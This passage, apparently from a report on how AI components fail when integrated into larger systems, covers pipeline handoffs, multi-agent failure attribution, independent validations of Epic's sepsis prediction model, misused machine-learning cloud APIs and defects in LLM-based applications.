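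The researchers picked the 77.4% system after seeing the test results, which exaggerates the gap, but the best-of-breed system still beat only 2 of the 25 others. A more serious weakness is that they chose GPT-4o for covering many recommended tests relative to the number it ordered, a ratio that did not correlate with correct diagnoses across all the systems. The experiment is therefore better evidence against choosing parts by convenient scores than for the claim that a truly better part makes a system worse.

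Chen, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems*, also chose the best model for each role, and it worked. In one artificial task, a system had to find an entry in a table of 200 entries and then solve the arithmetic question it contained. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always found the entry and Gemini 1.5 Pro always solved the question, so together they got everything right, although no single model did both well. Across several systems, the method raised accuracy by 5% to 70% compared with using one model throughout. Chen and colleagues conclude that a system's performance often improves as each part's does, but present this as an assumption that doesn't always hold.

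The two teams measured the parts differently, which probably explains much of the disagreement. Bedi and colleagues scored each model working alone and then combined the top scorers. Chen and colleagues had another language model judge each part on the inputs it received inside the system. Their table task also had an unusually clean handoff, because the solving model needed only the one question. *Optimas* (2025) explains that separately tuned parts can work badly together because an earlier part may have no information about which inputs suit the later ones. Its remedy is to train a score for each part that rises when the whole system's result improves.

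The closest recent parallel to the teddy bear example also concerns handoffs. *The Decomposition Tax* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 freely available models on solving mathematics problems in several stages. In one version, each stage received only the previous stage's output, much as the captioning system's language model received only a word list. In the other, every stage also received the original problem. On 200 problems from the MATH-500 benchmark, the model gemma-3-12B solved 15.0% in the first version and 55.5% in the second. It solved 79.5% when it worked in a single step, with no handoffs.

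Bu and colleagues then let only one stage see the problem again, in a pipeline where they knew which handoff lost information. Showing it to the stage before that handoff made the MATH-500 results worse than showing it to no stage, by between 0.5 and 7 points on all seven models tested. On GSM-Hard, another set of mathematics problems, this happened with only three of the seven. A builder would expect giving a stage more information to be harmless, although it is not quite the same as making the stage better. Showing the problem to the stage after the handoff worked well. For gemma-3-12B, it recovered 23.5 of the 25 points gained when every stage saw the problem. *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault* (2026) reports a related benefit. When later stages saw the problem again after an early fault, its measure of how much performance survived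 rose from 0.137 to 0.647 on one model.

The wording of a handoff between stages can matter as much as the model. In one three-stage pipeline, gemma-3-12B lost 36.5 points when the prompt for an early stage asked for a list of the quantities in a problem, but only 7 when the prompt also asked for every relationship between them. A list of quantities could be complete and correct under the first prompt and still lack what the next stage needed.

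This problem may be smaller with stronger models. *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of five common additions to a language model, such as tools, memory and planning instructions. On a question-answering benchmark scored from 0 to 1, a small model scored 0.233 with tools alone and 0.177 with all five additions. With the more capable Claude Haiku 4.5, the gap was under 1%. Liu studied adding parts rather than upgrading them, and used only one run for most of the models. Bu and colleagues found that newer models still lose accuracy at handoffs, by up to 37 points, but they tested only small models. None of these experiments shows whether the strongest models of 2026 behave the same way. They also cover only changes that builders made themselves, whereas an outside supplier can replace a model without the builder's involvement.

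### Tracing a failure to one part

When a system of language models fails, its builder at least has a log in plain language. Many such systems consist of agents, which are models that work through a task in steps and can use tools such as a web browser. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) examines 184 failures from 127 of these systems. Three experts spent 84 hours marking the agent and the step responsible for each failure. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers and settled those by discussion. The researchers then gave language models the same task. The best method for finding the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best method for finding the exact step was right only 14.2% of the time.

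In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) attribute the low scores largely to the assumption that each failure has one cause. They had three experts mark every harmful step in 289 failed runs, without asking them to agree. All three marked the same step in only 16.2% of cases, and 56.1% of the marked steps were marked by only one expert. The researchers also had six language models rank the steps and compared the results with the experts' votes. Five models did much better than chance throughout. The sixth, o3-mini, did so on hand-built systems but scored close to chance on automatically generated ones.

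That comparison doesn't show that the models can find causes, because In and colleagues changed both the task and the scoring. Their experts could mark as many steps as they liked, so some of the disagreement may concern minor mistakes rather than the main one. But the experts often disagreed even with complete logs, so better record-keeping would not be enough.

Part of the trouble is that "the cause" has several definitions, and the choice among them decides which team has to do the repair. Zhang and colleagues define it as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the same definition but notes that correcting any one of several steps can be enough. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) instead defines the cause as the earliest step after which no continuation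 could succeed. For the blender caption, the cause under the first definition is the detector, assuming that a correct word list would have led to a good caption. Under the second, if the 500 captions still included a good one, the cause is the reranker, which failed to choose it.

*BLADE* (2026) borrows from research on software contracts. It examines each handoff to separate errors that an agent introduced from errors that it inherited, much as an auditor of the tax software would. It treats these findings only as evidence, which a diagnosis of the whole run can override. There may also be no single faulty step. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "diffuse causation" for harm that comes from many actions that were each reasonable. In such cases, the participating agents can be blamed only as a group.

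Builders can also intervene in a system instead of reading its log, as Nushi and colleagues did with paid workers. Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Diagnosis Is Not Prescription*, used a stronger language model instead of workers. Their customer-service system had four modules, which rewrote the customer's request, planned, chose a tool and wrote the reply. They replaced one module's output at a time on 500 tasks and found that the router, which chose the tool, contributed most to failures.

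They then tried to repair it by adding five examples of corrected mistakes to its prompt. A separate model rated how severe the system's errors were, on an index that averaged 1.87 when the first action was right and 4.69 when it was wrong. With GPT-4o-mini in the modules, the corrections made the errors more severe, raising the index by 0.24. They raised it by 0.68 with Qwen3-32b and barely changed it with Llama 4 Scout. The same kind of correction worked better in the module that rewrote the request.

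Yoon and Kim suggest that later modules had adapted to the router's usual errors, as the captioning system's reranker might have adapted to the detector's. Their evidence is thin, since it comes from one system design and three models. The examples may have made the router choose worse tools, in which case no part had improved. Giving the router a stronger model changed almost nothing. Replacing its output with a correct action, which they tried with GPT-4o-mini and Llama 4 Scout, lowered the index by about 2 points. They had found a module whose perfect output would help a great deal, but none of the practical repairs they tried on it worked.

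## A sepsis predictor that hospitals bought and could not inspect

Unlike the researchers who corrected captions and could rerun their system, a hospital can't treat the same patients twice. It has to judge a prediction model by comparing past scores with what happened to the patients. Teams at several US hospitals have evaluated the Epic Sepsis Model this way. Its vendor, Epic Systems, makes the medical-records software that 56% of US hospitals and health systems used in 2021, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

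Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the patient's organs begin to fail. About one in three patients who die in US hospitals has it. Early antibiotics and fluids can save lives, but the first symptoms are vague, and doctors still miss many cases.

Epic released the model in 2018. It scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes, and the software can alert staff when the score reaches a threshold the hospital chooses. The first version was a logistic regression, a formula that gives each item in the patient's record a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a risk. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic developed it from 405,000 patient encounters (visits or stays).

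Epic's information sheet put the model's area under the curve, or AUC, at 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

Hospitals could see more of this model than buyers of most AI components can. In TechTarget's *Data Questions Sepsis Prediction Models, Predictive Analytics*, an Epic spokesperson said that customers' administrators could see the full formula and its inputs, and that Epic's customer website gave accuracy figures and information about training. Outside researchers had no such access and objected to the secrecy. Even customers could not examine the training patients, who came from three health systems that Epic did not name. The formula also doesn't show which of those patients Epic had counted as having sepsis,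 and this choice turned out to matter more than the weights.

### What Michigan measured

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) was the first large independent test of Epic's model. It used records from Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, which had not supplied any of Epic's training data. Between December 2018 and October 2019, 27,697 patients had 38,455 hospital stays, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. The model's AUC was 0.63.

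That figure describes how well the model ranks patients, and does not mean that it found 63% of the cases. How many it finds depends on the threshold. Michigan used a score of 6, and out of every 1,000 stays the results were roughly as follows:

- 66 patients developed sepsis. The model flagged 22 of them and missed 44.
- 934 patients did not develop sepsis. The model flagged 159 of them and correctly left 775 alone.

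The model's sensitivity, the share of sepsis cases it flagged, was therefore 22 out of 66, or 33%. Its positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who had sepsis, was 22 out of 181, or 12%, so staff would assess about eight flagged patients to find one case. Clinicians had already given timely antibiotics to all but about 5 of the 22. An alert was most likely to help those 5, who represent one in every 38 flagged patients when calculated from the unrounded figures.

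Alerts can also become a burden even if the software hasn't changed. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* describes how Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, a few weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses said they were getting too many. The new disease may have made the model less accurate, which would be a distribution shift, but even accurate alerts can be disruptive when a hospital is short of staff.

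### Two definitions of sepsis

Most of the dispute was about what the model was supposed to predict. Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes, the diagnoses that hospitals record to charge for treatment, and had counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or lab tests. The Michigan team used definitions close to those of two federal agencies, which include signs such as organ dysfunction, and excluded scores that came too late to serve as a warning.

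Karandeep Singh, who led the Michigan work, said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but its definition was imprecise and not the one that mattered to hospitals or patients. Billing practices differ between hospitals and even between departments. Using the moment of intervention as the onset also trains a model to identify the cases clinicians recognise, at the time they recognise them. Hospitals want warning of the cases clinicians would miss.

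In the terms of a contract, Epic guaranteed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 on the assumption that the buyer counted sepsis cases as Epic did. Two results suggest that counting them differently can account for much of the gap. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) mentions another group that tested the first version using diagnosis codes and measured 0.83, the top of Epic's range. That group's hospital also had different patients, so the definition may not be the whole explanation. Dutta and colleagues' own experiment, on a later version of the model, avoided this problem by judging the same scores for the same patients by three established definitions. The AUC was 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85, depending on the definition.

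Performance also depended on the hospital. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, from the University of Michigan, describes a study of nine hospitals in which the first version did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. As with the image classifier in the last section, a different mix of cases can lower an unchanged model's score.

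### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the 2021 findings. It told reporters that the Michigan researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid-response team that wants to check many patients, and that a higher one would give doctors and nurses fewer false alarms. It also said the researchers had left out the tuning a hospital must do before using the model. It argued that each health system has to set thresholds that balance missed cases against false alarms.

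The point about thresholds is true in general but a weak answer to this study. The threshold of 6 was within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8, and Michigan's own operations committee had chosen it for real alerts. A higher threshold would have cut the 159 false alarms, but the model would have missed at least as many of the 66 cases as the two-thirds it already missed. The choice of threshold also cannot explain the AUC of 0.63, because the AUC measures how patients rank against each other and does not depend on the threshold.

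The same objection applies to the tuning if tuning meant choosing a threshold, the only adjustment Epic described in detail. The weights in the first version were fixed. Epic's own figures also pointed to many false alarms at low thresholds. Aquino reported in 2019 that Epic put the model's positive predictive value at 16% with a threshold of 4 and 50% with a threshold of 40.

Epic had a stronger argument about benefit. It pointed out that real-time use of the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. These are the 5 per 1,000 in the calculation above, and a hospital with enough staff might accept 38 alerts for each of them. But clinicians may already have suspected sepsis in some patients whose antibiotics came late, and the study could not show whether an alert would have changed their treatment. Dutta and colleagues mention one hospital where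 the odds of dying from sepsis fell by 44% after alerts based on the model began. They consider this result prone to bias, partly because greater awareness may have led staff to diagnose milder cases, which would lower the death rate without saving anyone.

### Signs that a doctor already suspects sepsis

A prediction can be accurate but come too late to be useful. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis and orders a blood culture, a test for bacteria in the blood. The order enters the patient's record, the model's score rises, and an hour later the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. The model appears to have given an hour's warning, but the doctor already suspected sepsis. Researchers call this label leakage, because the inputs contain information about the answer the model is supposed to predict. The first version was especially prone to this because its inputs included antibiotics.

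Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured the effect on 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan between 2018 and 2020. They took each patient's highest score up to a chosen moment, then moved that moment earlier, finally to the first sign that a clinician had acted. That sign could be an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test doctors often use when they suspect sepsis).

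| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The same model at the same hospital therefore has an AUC above Epic's claim, close to Wong and colleagues' result, or slightly worse than chance, depending only on which scores count. Since 4.9% of all stays involved sepsis, the positive predictive value of 5% in the last row means that staff would have found about as many cases by picking the same number of patients at random.

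Clinicians acted before the formal criteria were met in about 85% of the sepsis cases, so the last row covers most of the patients a hospital would want warnings about. Part of the drop may be because these patients had had fewer tests, which left less data for the early scores. But the blood culture alone made a large difference. When Kamran and colleagues counted only scores from before the culture order, the AUC was 0.53, compared with 0.61 for scores from before any order for fluids. Jenna Wiens, the study's senior researcher, suggested in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) that some of the model's inputs encode clinicians' suspicion, perhaps unintentionally.

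A hospital administrator could have seen antibiotics in the formula and suspected a problem, but measuring the effect required a test that recorded when each order was placed.

### The second version

Epic released a revised model in 2022. The company told *Becker's Hospital Review* that it had begun work on the revision in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared. The new model uses gradient-boosted trees, which add together the outputs of many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of those before it, so it is harder to interpret than a list of weights.

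The other two changes addressed the mismatches directly. Epic adopted Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition of sepsis that requires signs of both organ dysfunction and suspected infection. An Epic spokesperson said Sepsis-3 had not existed when the company developed the first model, but the definition was in print by 2016, two years before that model's release. Epic also began recommending that each hospital tune the model by training it on its own patients before using it, according to company documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*.

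In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested this version on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had tuned it on local records. They set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of cases, then compared the results.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
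|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

Epic's own AUC range for this version was 0.83 to 0.86, and the only source the researchers could cite for it was a video call with two Epic employees. Michigan's measured AUC was 0.01 to 0.04 below Epic's figures, compared with at least 0.13 below for the earlier version, and two of the four sites measured a higher AUC than Epic reported. Dutta and colleagues found a similar result at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the northeastern US, where the AUC under Sepsis-3 was 0.89 and Epic's figures were 0.84 to 0.88.

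The revision closed most of the gap on this measure, partly because Epic and the evaluators now count sepsis in the same way. The model also improved. The 2026 study calculated both versions' scores for the same patients under the same definition, and the new version did better at every site than the old one, whose AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The comparison somewhat favours the new version, because it had trained on that definition and on local patients. The results also don't show how the model would do at a hospital that skipped the local training.

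The bottom row of the table is another reason for caution. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded everyone who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count. At Michigan this removed 30% of the cases. If those cases count as missed, the model caught about 42% of all sepsis there, not 60%. Many of the excluded patients, however, may have been so ill on arrival that no prediction would have helped.

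### Whether the new scores come early enough

The new version does much better on Kamran and colleagues' test. In the four-system study, counting only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or cultures lowered the AUC by no more than about 0.03 at any site, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Among the cases the model caught, the typical warning came from 1.4 hours (Emory) to 7.1 hours (Michigan) before clinicians acted.

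Dutta and colleagues also concluded that performance did not drop significantly before clinicians recognised sepsis, but their results support this less well. Under Sepsis-3, they set the onset at the first culture or antibiotic, so for patients with sepsis the main analysis already excluded later scores. Excluding them again could hardly change the result. The lactate order was a more independent check. Counting only scores from before it lowered the AUC from 0.89 to 0.75, but another measure, which rises with the share of patients who have sepsis, went up from 0.24 to 0.38. This suggests that the check also changed which patients were being compared, so clinicians' suspicion leaking into the scores may explain only some of the drop.

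No version of this test can measure how well the model finds cases that doctors overlook. The Sepsis-3 definition brought Epic and the hospitals into agreement, but it still depends on what clinicians do. As these studies apply it, it requires a culture and antibiotics as evidence of suspected infection. A patient whose infection nobody suspected or treated therefore counts as not having sepsis, and an alert for that patient counts as a false alarm.

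In the four-system study, the alerts may also have prompted doctors to order cultures and antibiotics, which would turn some false alarms into confirmed cases. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this but note that the rate of sepsis did not change after the new model arrived. Clinicians at Mass General Brigham could not see the scores, so the scores could not have had this effect there, which makes the hospital system's 0.89 useful support.

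Staff would see less improvement than the AUC suggests. By the table's figures, in 1,000 stays at Michigan the new version would flag about 190 patients to catch 25 of 41 cases, while the old one flagged 181 to catch 22 of 66. The new version catches a larger share of cases but flags about as many patients, and roughly seven in eight flags are still false. If an alert counts as correct only when sepsis begins within 12 hours, staff at the four systems would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduces their number but doesn't make any of them more accurate.

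In April 2026 Anuja Vaidya, a health-care journalist, reported Epic's response to a review of several of its prediction tools. Epic said that the review mostly covered first-generation models, that the four-system study independently validated its current one, and that it already advised customers to validate models locally. The study's AUC figures support the claim of validation, but the study also warns of low positive predictive value and large differences between hospitals. As of August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, used the new version but that more than 100 organisations still used the original.

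### Validation by the buyer

A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many sepsis cases. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch the same share of cases that Emory caught at 37, so using 37 at Michigan would have missed many more cases. No supplier can work out the right threshold in advance without the hospital's records.

Mass General Brigham's preparation shows how much work the buyer may have to do. Its staff matched the model's inputs to the hospitals' own data fields and trained it on about 250,000 past encounters. They then ran it for almost six months, calculating scores every 15 minutes without showing them to clinicians, and compared the scores with patient outcomes in 198,494 later encounters. A similar integration test of the first version, with the hospital's own definition of sepsis and a cut-off at the first clinical order, would have exposed the problem before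 any nurse received an alert.

An editorial published with the 2021 study had already urged health systems to employ data scientists who could do such work, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. Large academic hospitals have people with these skills, but many smaller ones do not. Wong and colleagues write that health systems commonly install such tools without doing their own validation.

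In December 2023, the US health department finalised a rule known as HTI-1. From January 2025, the rule required developers of certified medical-records software to tell customers certain facts about the predictive tools they supply, including how they selected the training data and tested the tools. Such disclosures could have prompted a hospital to ask how Epic had defined sepsis, though the hospital would still have needed its own records to discover the 0.63. In December 2025, the department proposed removing these requirements as part of a wider reduction in its software rules.

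## How often builders misread the AI components they use

Epic's sepsis model is one product, and it has had far more outside testing than most. To learn how common such mismatches are, researchers have interviewed people who build with trained models and read the source code of hundreds of applications. They found mistakes in most of these applications, though many of the mistakes only wasted time or money.

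### Information that never reached the integrator

Lewis, Bellomo and Ozkaya (2021), in *Characterizing and Detecting Mismatch in Machine-Learning-Enabled Systems*, gathered examples from 20 people who had developed or deployed such systems. They interviewed each person for an hour between November 2019 and July 2020. They counted an example as a mismatch if someone had wrongly assumed something about part of the system and sharing information would have prevented the problem.

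The interviews yielded 140 mismatches, each involving up to three missing pieces of information. The team sorted 232 of these pieces by subject. Of those, 36% concerned the trained model, 16% the computing environment in which it would run, and 15% the task it was meant to perform. The rest concerned data and the development environment.

Within the trained-model group, the most common gaps were in test cases and specifications, with about 14 examples each. One software engineer had never got the data scientists to describe or specify their components, or to suggest a test that would reproduce their results. Others received the data scientists' own test data but found it unsuitable for integration testing. It listed exact outputs, although a statistical model should be tested against an acceptable range. It also left out faulty inputs and inputs unlike the training data, so the tests would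 miss faults such as a sensor reporting -1.

In a follow-up survey of 31 practitioners, 15 of them from the interviews, data scientists and software engineers appeared to value different information. All 16 data scientists rated evaluation results as important or very important, compared with 8 of the 10 software engineers. For test cases, the figures were 14 of 16 and 10 of 10. Each gap is only two people, so the survey is weak evidence for the team's suggestion that differing priorities contribute to mismatches.

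The interviews cannot show how much of the trouble with AI components comes from poor communication, because the team excluded every problem that communication would not have solved. For instance, it left out projects that failed because they had too little data to train a good model. The team also had no count of projects that went well, and it interviewed only its own contacts, most of them data scientists.

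Still, the examples bear on the claim about black boxes, because by the team's criteria somebody on the project could have supplied the information the engineers lacked, and providing test cases doesn't require understanding a model's weights. Lewis and colleagues therefore planned to turn their categories into machine-readable descriptions that software could compare.

### Misused cloud services

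Many builders never meet the people who trained their model. Google and Amazon sell access to models through cloud services. A program sends the model an image, a recording or a text and receives a result, following a set of rules called an API (application programming interface). Integrators can't see how the model works internally, so they rely on its documentation and the results it returns.

*Are Machine Learning Cloud APIs Used Correctly?* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2021) found at least one misuse in about 69% of the 360 open-source applications it examined, in the versions current on 1 August 2020. The researchers checked about 1,200 randomly selected applications published on GitHub and kept those that addressed a real problem and did more than print the model's answer. A third worked with images or video, a third with language and a third with speech. Few users had reported misuses,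 so two of the researchers inspected every use of a machine learning cloud service themselves. When they suspected a misuse, they ran the application and compared it with an alternative they had designed.

An application called JournalBot misused Google's service for detecting the sentiment of a text. The service returns a score from -1 (negative) to 1 (positive) and a magnitude, which measures the strength of the emotion from 0 upward with no limit. Google advises programmers in its documentation to treat a text as neutral if either number is close to zero, for example if the score is between -0.15 and 0.15. JournalBot instead displayed an encouraging message whenever the average score of a user's journal fell below 0. A dull but contented entry with a score of -0.05 would therefore prompt a message saying that its writer might be having a hard time.

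Of the 62 applications that used this service, 24 misread its results. The researchers also wrote a program to detect applications that never used both numbers, and it flagged 360 of 975. They checked 30 of the flagged applications by hand and found one false alarm.

Another misuse was calling the wrong service. The application Whats-In-Your-Fridge suggests recipes from a photograph of the inside of a refrigerator. Its programmers used image classification, which returns one description of the whole picture, when they needed object detection, which returns a description of each object. If the refrigerator holds milk, eggs and lettuce, the application will miss most of them. Phoenix, which warns users of fire, contained the same mistake and was likely to miss small flames. Its developers confirmed the bug. Of the 57 applications that used either service, 5 used the wrong one.

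Unclear documentation caused some misuses but not others. Google offered one service for reading short texts in images and another for long documents, and did not clearly explain how much their accuracy differed. In the researchers' tests, the short-text service had an error rate of about 18% on handwritten paragraphs, while the long-document service made almost no mistakes. The sentiment rule was in the documentation, but programmers overlooked it, much as the Mars Climate Orbiter's programmers did not follow their interface document.

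Many of the misuses counted in the 69% figure could crash an application or slow it down rather than produce wrong answers. The most common, found in 206 applications, was sending inputs without checking that the service would accept them. None of the 206 handled the error that a rejected input causes, so they could crash. One opened a door after comparing faces, and would fail with any camera whose pictures exceeded Amazon's limit of 5 megabytes. In 106 applications, many of them also among the 206, the programmers sent pictures at a higher resolution than the models could benefit from, which only made the applications slower. A program for meeting reports spent 410 seconds on a text analysis that took 0.97 seconds through a different call to the same supplier.

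At most 39 applications, or 11% of the sample, fall into the categories for calling the wrong service on accuracy grounds or misreading its output. More applications may give wrong answers, because Wan and colleagues looked for misread output only in the sentiment service. These errors are the hardest to notice. The researchers call them accuracy bugs because the application keeps running but does its job less well than it could. Its developers can easily blame the model for their own mistake, which is often simple to fix.

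### Defects in applications built on language models

Builders have less to go on with a large language model, which accepts and returns almost any text, than with a sentiment score, which has a fixed format and a documented meaning. Shao, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Correctly Integrated into Software Systems?*, studied 100 open-source applications that combined such a model with a vector database. The database stores passages of text, each with a list of numbers (a vector) that represents its meaning. When a user asks a question, the application finds the passages whose vectors are closest to the question's and adds them to the model's prompt.

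The researchers read more than 3,000 problem reports about these applications, confirmed 320 defects, and searched every application for similar ones. They ended with 546 defects of 18 types, and 77% of the applications had more than three types. The table gives the number of applications with each defect. A total below 100 means that the defect could arise only in some applications, such as the 13 that ran a model or database on their own machines.

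| Defect | Applications affected | Consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt longer than the model accepts | 85 of 100 | Crashes, wrong output |
| No check on the format of inputs | 83 of 100 | Crashes, wrong output |
| Prompt without enough context or instructions | 77 of 100 | Wrong output |
| Database search that misses relevant text or returns irrelevant text | 45 of 100 | Wrong output, higher cost |
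| Loss of earlier parts of a conversation | 44 of 100 | Wrong output |
| Unnecessary output | 36 of 100 | Slowness, higher cost, inconvenience |
| Output format that the next part cannot use | 26 of 100 | Crashes, wrong output, inconvenience |
| Poor memory management | 23 of 100 | Crashes, slowness |
| Documents split in the wrong places | 22 of 100 | Wrong output |
| Poor conversion of text to vectors | 15 of 100 | Crashes, wrong output, higher cost |
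| No instructions against unwanted behaviour | 14 of 100 | Wrong output |
| Poor error handling | 10 of 100 | Crashes |
| Database entries that overwrite each other | 8 of 100 | Crashes, wrong output, security risk |
| No final answer at the end of a conversation | 21 of 24 | Inconvenience |
| Data exposed to other users | 10 of 19 | Security risk |
| Tasks competing for the same processors or memory | 12 of 13 | Crashes, slowness |
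| Connection lost when the user pauses | 11 of 13 | Crashes |
| Model and next part running at different speeds | 10 of 13 | Crashes, slowness |

Some of these are straightforward mismatches. The programmers of langchain-chatbot assumed that the language model would always work faster than the code that processed its output. Both parts worked and neither was unusually slow, but in a test on 20 résumés, GPT-4 took 0.82 seconds per file and the code took 0.66, so the code ran out of output to process and crashed.

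Other mismatches cause no visible error. An application called Webui calculated each document's vector from its topic labels and used the vector to identify the document. When a user added a document with the same labels as an existing one, the new document replaced the old one. The finance module of h2oGPT needed the model's output to be in JSON, a structured text format. The model sometimes produced a different format, which caused an obvious failure, but it could also produce valid JSON with a wrongly formatted time, which the module would accept.

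Shao and colleagues counted a failure as an integration failure only if changing how the parts interact, without altering the model, could alleviate it. This is sensible, but "alleviate" is a low bar. DB-GPT, for example, uses a language model to turn requests into database queries. On 1,534 requests, 24% of its queries contained syntax errors. Simple rules, or asking the model again with the error message included, could fix about a quarter of those. The integrator was responsible for that quarter, but the other three-quarters look more like a weakness of the model.

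A few of the defects are also matters of opinion. RealChar, which imitates fictional characters, says it is a language model when a user asks whether it is an AI. The researchers count this as a defect, but many people would want it to answer that way. As with the photograph captions, no specification defines the correct answer.

The most common defect may have become rarer, because newer models accept much longer prompts than the 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words) that limited one of these applications. However, Shao and colleagues expected carelessly built applications to fill a larger allowance too. Users reported 320 of the 546 defects, which may be a more lasting result. Developers had missed these in their own tests, and the researchers found the other 226 themselves.

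### Reading the percentages

The misuse figures of 69% of applications in 2020 and 77% in 2024 measure different things, so they don't show that misuse rose. The 2020 figure covers applications with at least one misuse, including those that were merely slow. The 2024 figure covers applications with more than three of 18 types of defect, in a different kind of software. By the 2020 standard, the 2024 figure would be at least 85%, since that many applications could exceed the model's length limit.

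The figures are also not failure rates for products people rely on. Both samples came from public code on GitHub. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that some of their applications may have had few real users. Shao and colleagues required an active community but took candidates in the order GitHub's search listed them. Commercial firms may test more carefully than volunteers, or they may build larger systems with more places for a mismatch, so the figures could be too high or too low for commercial products. Inspecting an application's code also misses faults outside it, such as a host's errors in running a model's weights.

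Neither team examined ordinary software for comparison, and both accept that similar problems occur there. Calling the wrong function and misreading its result are old mistakes, and the Aesop team ran into four kinds of mismatch without using any AI. To test whether AI components are worse, somebody would have to inspect matched applications, some built on trained models and some on conventional services, with equal effort. The studies therefore establish only that misuse was common in the applications they sampled. The accuracy bugs are real but limited evidence that black boxes make misuse harder to find, and the studies provide less evidence that black boxes make it more likely.

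### Faults between agents

Builders of agent systems connect several language models, each of which is both a component and a user of other components. In 2025 Cemri and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, published a taxonomy of how such systems fail. For its first version, expert annotators studied five open-source frameworks (software kits for building agent systems) on 150 tasks and identified 14 kinds of failure, according to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) describes the later dataset of more than 1,600 annotated runs from seven frameworks.

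The taxonomy has three groups. The first covers faults in the design of the system, such as an agent ignoring the instructions for its task. The second covers misalignment between agents, such as when an agent acts on an ambiguous request without asking for clarification, fails to pass on relevant information, or ignores what another agent has sent it. The third covers checking, and includes runs that stop too early and agents that approve a wrong result.

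*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies the taxonomy to agents that estimated probabilities in sequence. In one run, the later agents did not check whether the evidence they received had any substance, and the system still produced a confident estimate. The Ariane computer similarly treated a diagnostic pattern as flight data. Another run did not fit cleanly into any of the 14 categories, so the categories are not exact.

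Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models alone would not remove all these failures, because a badly organised system can fail even when its agents are capable. They also tried defining roles more clearly and coordinating the agents differently, and found that these changes were not enough either. Their conclusion is consistent with the handoff experiments above, though it is based on models from 2025 or earlier.

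Formatting errors can cause more than half of an AI system's failures. *MASLab* (2025) analyses a system called AgentVerse, in which one step requires a model to list a set number of agents in a fixed format. With a mid-sized model, Qwen-2.5-14B, formatting errors caused 57% of the failures on a set of mathematics problems and 53% on a broader test of knowledge and reasoning. The system produced no final answer in these cases, so they do not show whether the model could have solved the problem. The researchers chose this combination of system and model because its results were an outlier, so it should not be treated as typical of agent systems.

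Subtler faults are harder to count. *MAESTRO* (2026) reports that faulty runs often finish without any error signal, and that language models used as judges disagree about the causes even when given the same material. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) offers a newer taxonomy but bases it only on runs that ended in a wrong answer. If agents fail to share information just as often in successful runs, studying only failed runs would overstate the harm this causes.

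### Tools that do something other than their description

Agents also use ordinary programs as tools. Here the language model can misread the component, whose code it does not see. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). *DADL* (2026) explains that the agent's software requests a list of tools from a server and receives each tool's name, a description in words and a formal list of the inputs it accepts. The protocol standardises this exchange but not the content of the descriptions, so a tool can follow the protocol and still have a misleading description.

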